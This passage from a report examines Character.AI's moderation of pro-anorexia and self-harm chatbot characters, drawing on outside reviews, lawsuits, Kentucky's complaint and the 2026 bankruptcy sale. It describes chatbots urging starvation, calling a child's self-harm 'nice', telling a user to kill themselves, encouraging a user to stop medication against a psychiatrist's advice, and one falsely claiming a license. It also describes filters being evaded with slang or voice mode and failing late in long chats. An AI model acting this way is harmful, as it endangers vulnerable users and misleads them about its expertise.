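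Reporters also could not see the profiles that the blocklists stopped before publication. The lists might have caught ninety-nine pro-anorexia characters for each one that Futurism found. The company could have answered its critics by publishing the number of characters blocked, but it gave Futurism no such figure.

Futurism found the characters through simple keyword searches, so the size of the platform doesn't explain why they were there. A moderator could have run the same searches and read only the results, starting with the most used characters. "ANGST Scaramouche" would have been near the top of any such list. Looking back in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026), Dupré called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", which fairly describes the removals she and her colleagues could observe.

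A more serious difficulty is that recovery characters and pro-anorexia ones share vocabulary, so deleting every match would have removed both. Perella also had a point when he told TechCrunch that some personal conversations with an AI can do good, such as rehearsing a hard talk with a parent. This is a strong reason not to delete matches automatically, but a weak reason not to have a person read them, since a person could have judged "Ana" in a moment.

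The company also relied on its disclaimer, which told users to treat everything a character said as fiction. This is reasonable for a vampire romance but doesn't work for a diet plan, which does the same damage whoever is supposed to have written it. The platform should also have stopped treating a chat as fiction once the user said the harm was real. Dupré told "ANGST Scaramouche" that she was talking about harm in the real world, but the pop-up, which had appeared once, did not come back.

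The company was able to delete characters in bulk. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that it removed imitations of copyrighted characters in late 2024. It missed some, and a franchise name is easier to search for than a theme. Still, the company had searched the whole site for those characters, and there is no public record of a similar sweep for pro-anorexia coaches.

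## Later outside reviews and court filings

Between March 2025 and January 2026, outside groups published four reviews that included tests of Character.AI characters. The earliest, Graphika's *Character Flaws*, covers harmful characters on five platforms and the online communities that build them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a product review by a nonprofit that advises parents about media, followed in April. Researchers posed as children for ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested "therapist" characters for two consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America.

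| Review | Characters tested | Test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Graphika | Found by searching for harmful themes; total not given | Ages not given |
| Common Sense Media | Total not given | Modeled on teenagers and adults |
| ParentsTogether Action | 50, chosen to appeal to children | Five, registered as aged 13 to 15 |
| Hengesbach and Winters | Four "therapists" and a "psychiatrist" | One adult |

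Only Graphika searched for characters about eating disorders and self-harm, as Futurism had. The other three mostly measured how the company's model and filters behave when a conversation with an ordinary character turns dangerous.

### Anorexia coaches in January 2025

Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters that were live on 31 January 2025. That was about two months after Character.AI deleted "4n4 Coach" and "Ana", and seven weeks after it announced its new filters.

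Graphika found that Character.AI was still hosting anorexia coaches. "Disordered Ana" had more than 3,000 chats and greeted Graphika's analyst with a taunt about failing to starve. "Ed coach" had more than 5,000. Another character, with more than 15,000 chats, was one of the "numerous" characters Graphika described on Character.AI and other platforms that insult users to make them eat less.

This is stronger evidence of poor enforcement than Futurism's original finding, because the company by then knew about such characters and had removed some. Either it missed "Disordered Ana" or someone created the character afterwards. The name should have been easy to flag, since few harmless characters would have "disordered" in their names.

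The self-harm characters Graphika found varied more. Some began by talking about their own self-harm without urging the user to do anything. Others opened with a scene in which the user and the character hurt themselves together, which is much closer to promotion. Graphika thought these characters probably met a social need, since people in self-harm communities often say they joined to feel less alone.

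Not all of this evidence concerns Character.AI. One self-harm conversation that Graphika reproduced came from a rival, Charstar AI, which the person who posted it called "darker than character ai". Graphika also described an anorexia "buddy" that cheerfully claimed to be fasting along with the analyst, but did not name the platform. It found more than 10,000 characters that sexualized minors, most of them on Chub AI. It gave no total for eating disorder or self-harm characters on any platform, so how common they were on Character.AI remained unknown.

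Some indirect evidence suggests that Character.AI mattered to these communities. Graphika found most of the discussion about making and using such characters on X and Tumblr, where people mainly discussed Character.AI, though that may only reflect its size. Graphika's analysts also easily got similar coaching from general-purpose chatbots, so Character.AI's model was not the only one that would produce it. On a character platform, however, people can come across a coach that someone else has already created, even if they have never thought of asking for one.

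### Plain statements and hints

Common Sense Media tested Character.AI with guidance from two specialists at a Stanford mental health lab. When a tester's message contained an obvious sign of self-harm, the platform generally replied with a suicide hotline notice or something else appropriate. That is much better than the three pop-ups Dupré saw in 16 conversations in October 2024. The comparison is rough because Common Sense Media does not report how many messages it tried, but it suggests that the company had improved the pop-up's trigger.

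The testers had more trouble when they only hinted at danger. In one conversation, a tester talked about hearing voices, not eating and going on an extreme "cleanse", along with other signs of mania. The character's replies expressed some concern at first, but later ones were enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people. The messages may not have looked alarming individually, a difficulty with implicit signals that Saltz and Leibowicz describe.

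Another tester told a "boyfriend" character that they felt fat and needed to lose weight. The character was supportive at first, but dismissive when it brought the subject up again much later. Common Sense Media also found that switching to voice mode seemed to remove the safeguards for some testers on teenagers' accounts. The group's examples involved sexual role-play and dangerous instructions, so they don't show whether the self-harm safeguards also failed in voice mode.

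Common Sense Media's summary refers to "documented cases of AI companions encouraging self-harm". Its sources for these cases are lawsuits and press reports, including Futurism's, so it is not independent confirmation of what Futurism found.

ParentsTogether Action, working with another advocacy group, the Heat Initiative, gave much more detail about its method. Its researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and registered an account for each. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the youngest the site allowed. For each child, they picked ten characters that suited her or his interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters, then talked for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that held the most developed conversations.

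The group logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours. It classed 98 of them under "violence, harm to self, and harm to others" and 58 under mental health risks. The first category also covers drugs, weapons and kidnapping plots, and the group did not count self-harm separately, so the headline rate of one harmful reply every five minutes can't be used as a rate for self-harm. Most of the harmful replies involved sexual grooming or emotional manipulation.

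"Emma", a 13-year-old with depression, told a character based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, that she felt sad all the time. When she tried to tell it that she hurt herself, the platform blocked her message and showed a helpline. She then said the same thing in slang, and the character replied, "that sounds nice".

The company's filter did good by recognizing a plain disclosure and offering help, but it also did harm by stopping a child from finishing what she was trying to say. Emma could then continue the chat, which matches TechCrunch's account of the December 2024 filters better than CBS News' report that the company would end such conversations. The character's second reply shows that the filter still depended on recognizing particular words.

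In the other conversation, Emma told a character based on the manga *One Piece* that she wanted to be a pirate. It replied that she should get used to hunger and pain, and advised her to fast. The advice was about how Emma should prepare herself, though it might pass as hardship in an adventure story. Emma had given her age, and her account also declared it.

The researchers had chosen both characters because they appeal to children, not because of any connection with self-harm. Even if Character.AI had perfectly enforced its rule against harmful profiles, both would probably have stayed online, so ParentsTogether Action found a different problem from Futurism's. Because far more children look for Eeyore than for an anorexia coach, the problem ParentsTogether Action found is arguably the larger one.

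ParentsTogether Action also created and published its own character, which became available immediately with no apparent safety review. The test doesn't rule out automatic screening, but it suggests that no person reviewed the character before the public could use it.

### Long conversations with "therapists"

Hengesbach and Winters report five conversations, each roughly 100 to 200 messages long. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with a prescribed antidepressant. At first the characters warned against stopping the drug suddenly. Two of the five eventually supported stopping it and gave the user a plan, and one of those two encouraged the user to set aside the psychiatrist's advice.

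This test covered medical advice, not self-harm, and five conversations are too few to give a failure rate. It does show that a safeguard can work early in a conversation and fail later. Hengesbach and Winters cite OpenAI's admission that its own safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. They ask whether a chatbot that at first refuses to encourage self-harm will still refuse on the twelfth request, but they did not test this. If safeguards against self-harm weaken in the same way, brief tests like Common Sense Media's hotline prompts would make the platform look safer than it is for its heaviest users.

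Hengesbach and Winters also cite the company's written rules. The Terms and Guidelines forbid creators from making characters that give medical advice, yet such characters were easy to find, and one falsely claimed to be licensed. The company's notice about professional advice disappeared once the user began to type. They conclude that the company "should enforce its own policies". They read the medical advice rule broadly enough that it might also have covered the crisis supporter "Conforto".

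### The suit over Sewell Setzer's death

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, also involved an ordinary character rather than one devoted to suicide. She alleged that the chatbots used sexually explicit and abusive language with him, that he withdrew from the people around him, and that the chatbots neither intervened nor gave him resources when he shared suicidal thoughts. The family of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, made similar allegations in a separate suit.

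According to Garcia's suit, Setzer exchanged his last messages with the chatbot seconds before he died. As Hengesbach and Winters quote them, neither message mentions death or suicide, so neither would have set off a phrase trigger like the one the company described in October 2024.

On 7 January 2026, news outlets reported that Character.AI had agreed to settle five families' lawsuits, including both of these. The parties did not immediately disclose the terms. Horwitz reports that Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders, also settled Garcia's suit.

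The parties settled before a trial, so no court ruled on what caused Setzer's death. In April 2025, Common Sense Media stated as fact that a companion had encouraged him to take his own life, though this was still an untested allegation. Horwitz wrote "allegedly," which is still accurate. A trial might also have made the company's moderation records public.

### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky sued the company and its two founders the next day. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state wants civil penalties, the company's profits and a permanent injunction (a court order binding the company's future conduct).

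Kentucky's case against Character.AI rests largely on consumer protection law. In the introduction to the *Complaint* (2026), Attorney General Russell Coleman therefore judges the company by what it told the public, such as its promise that children's safety was a "top priority". His introduction does not mention the company's ban on glorifying self-harm. That rule is addressed to creators, whereas a consumer protection case is about what customers were led to expect. A state could still argue that a published ban misleads parents if the company doesn't enforce it.

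Coleman alleges that the platform lacks "adequate content filtering" and that the company exposed Kentucky's children to an experiment "without any—let alone adequate or effective—safety measures". Outside tests make the first claim plausible. The second is overstated, because Common Sense Media's testers got hotline notices and the platform blocked Emma's first disclosure.

The introduction's evidence on self-harm is also thin. Coleman cites Common Sense Media for the statement that chatbots "encourage and trivialize" self-harm, but its testers found that the platform generally handled obvious cases properly. They needed subtler prompts to get a bad response.

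Coleman's argument about the founders' attitude to risk is better supported. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, citing unresolved safety and moderation concerns. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that he had wanted to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can". This helps show what the founders knew in 2022, but it is weak evidence of how the company moderated characters three years later.

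Coleman is also skeptical of the November 2025 ban on open-ended chat for minors. He alleges that children could still get in with a false birth date, though the company says it added age checks, and that they could still set up violent and romantic scenarios through a feature called Stories.

Kentucky had blacked out many of its specific allegations in January. On 7 October 2026 it filed an unredacted version, which Coleman's office shared with Reuters. Horwitz's report on the filing describes transcripts that the state dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended starving to lose weight. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was thinking about cutting and suggested a way to make it more intense. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it does not give every user's age.

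If the transcripts are genuine and complete, these replies are worse than most of what Futurism published. The 2026 Guidelines cover them better than the 2024 Terms do, because insulting someone and telling them to starve encourages an eating disorder but doesn't glorify one. Neither document fits well, though, since both are written for users and the company's own model generated these replies.

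The unredacted filing also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help center, sent three months after the company announced its new classifiers. The user complained that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill "kid" and told them to kill themselves. This is the most useful internal evidence made public so far, because it indicates that a user reported a severe failure directly to the company. Horwitz does not report what the company did next, which matters more for judging enforcement than what the chatbot said. With millions of users, the email could reflect a rare lapse. It would be damning if the company had received many similar emails and taken no action, but nobody has published evidence of that.

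The users may have been children in distress, adults testing the limits or people who had deliberately chosen an abusive character. The insults about weight resemble the characters Graphika found in January 2025 that were meant to shame users into eating less. The public evidence doesn't show whether the transcript came from one of those, which would mean the company failed to remove a forbidden character, or from an ordinary companion, in which case the problem was in the model and its filters.

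Oberoi tried and failed to get similar replies in October 2026, but this can't disprove what Kentucky alleges about 2025, when the safeguards were different. Before the attempt, the company had announced further measures to direct users who mention self-harm or suicide to support and to monitor conversations more closely, according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company did not immediately respond to Horwitz, though it has said it prioritizes users' safety. No court has ruled on Kentucky's allegations.

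### Bankruptcy and the states' warning

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in the case. Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia's suit and reported finding potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. They pointed out that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and warned that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

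The warning is sound, because the company chose to end open-ended chat for minors and a new owner could reverse that decision. A new owner could also change the ban on glorifying self-harm, which is part of the company's own Terms. Kentucky's proposed injunction could make some limits compulsory if the state wins and the order binds the new owner.

On 23 November a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general challenged the terms of the planned auction. The company proposed to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), some of the chats were about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data also included risk scores the company gave to users it flagged.

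The risk scores suggest that the company could identify at least some users it thought were in danger or dangerous to others, although the states do not explain how it calculated the scores or what it did with them. The attorneys general also objected that the company had told bidders more about its safety failures than it had told the court. Such records might show what outside tests cannot, including how many harmful characters the company found and how quickly it acted on reports.

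The bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI named it in court papers. The judge required Character.AI to disclose who was behind the company. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The opening offer was $10 million.

It won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, with a separate $20 million bid.

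The company now says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data. This answers part of the states' objection, but the sale could still include the account of a child who registered as an adult, unless the company's age checks caught the false birth date. The buyer will take over users' characters and chat histories, so any harmful characters still on the platform could pass to it. The company describes the buyer as committed to its "high safety and privacy standards" but lists no specific safeguards that the buyer must keep.

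The sale still needs the court's approval. As of 5 December, state regulators were still objecting. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.
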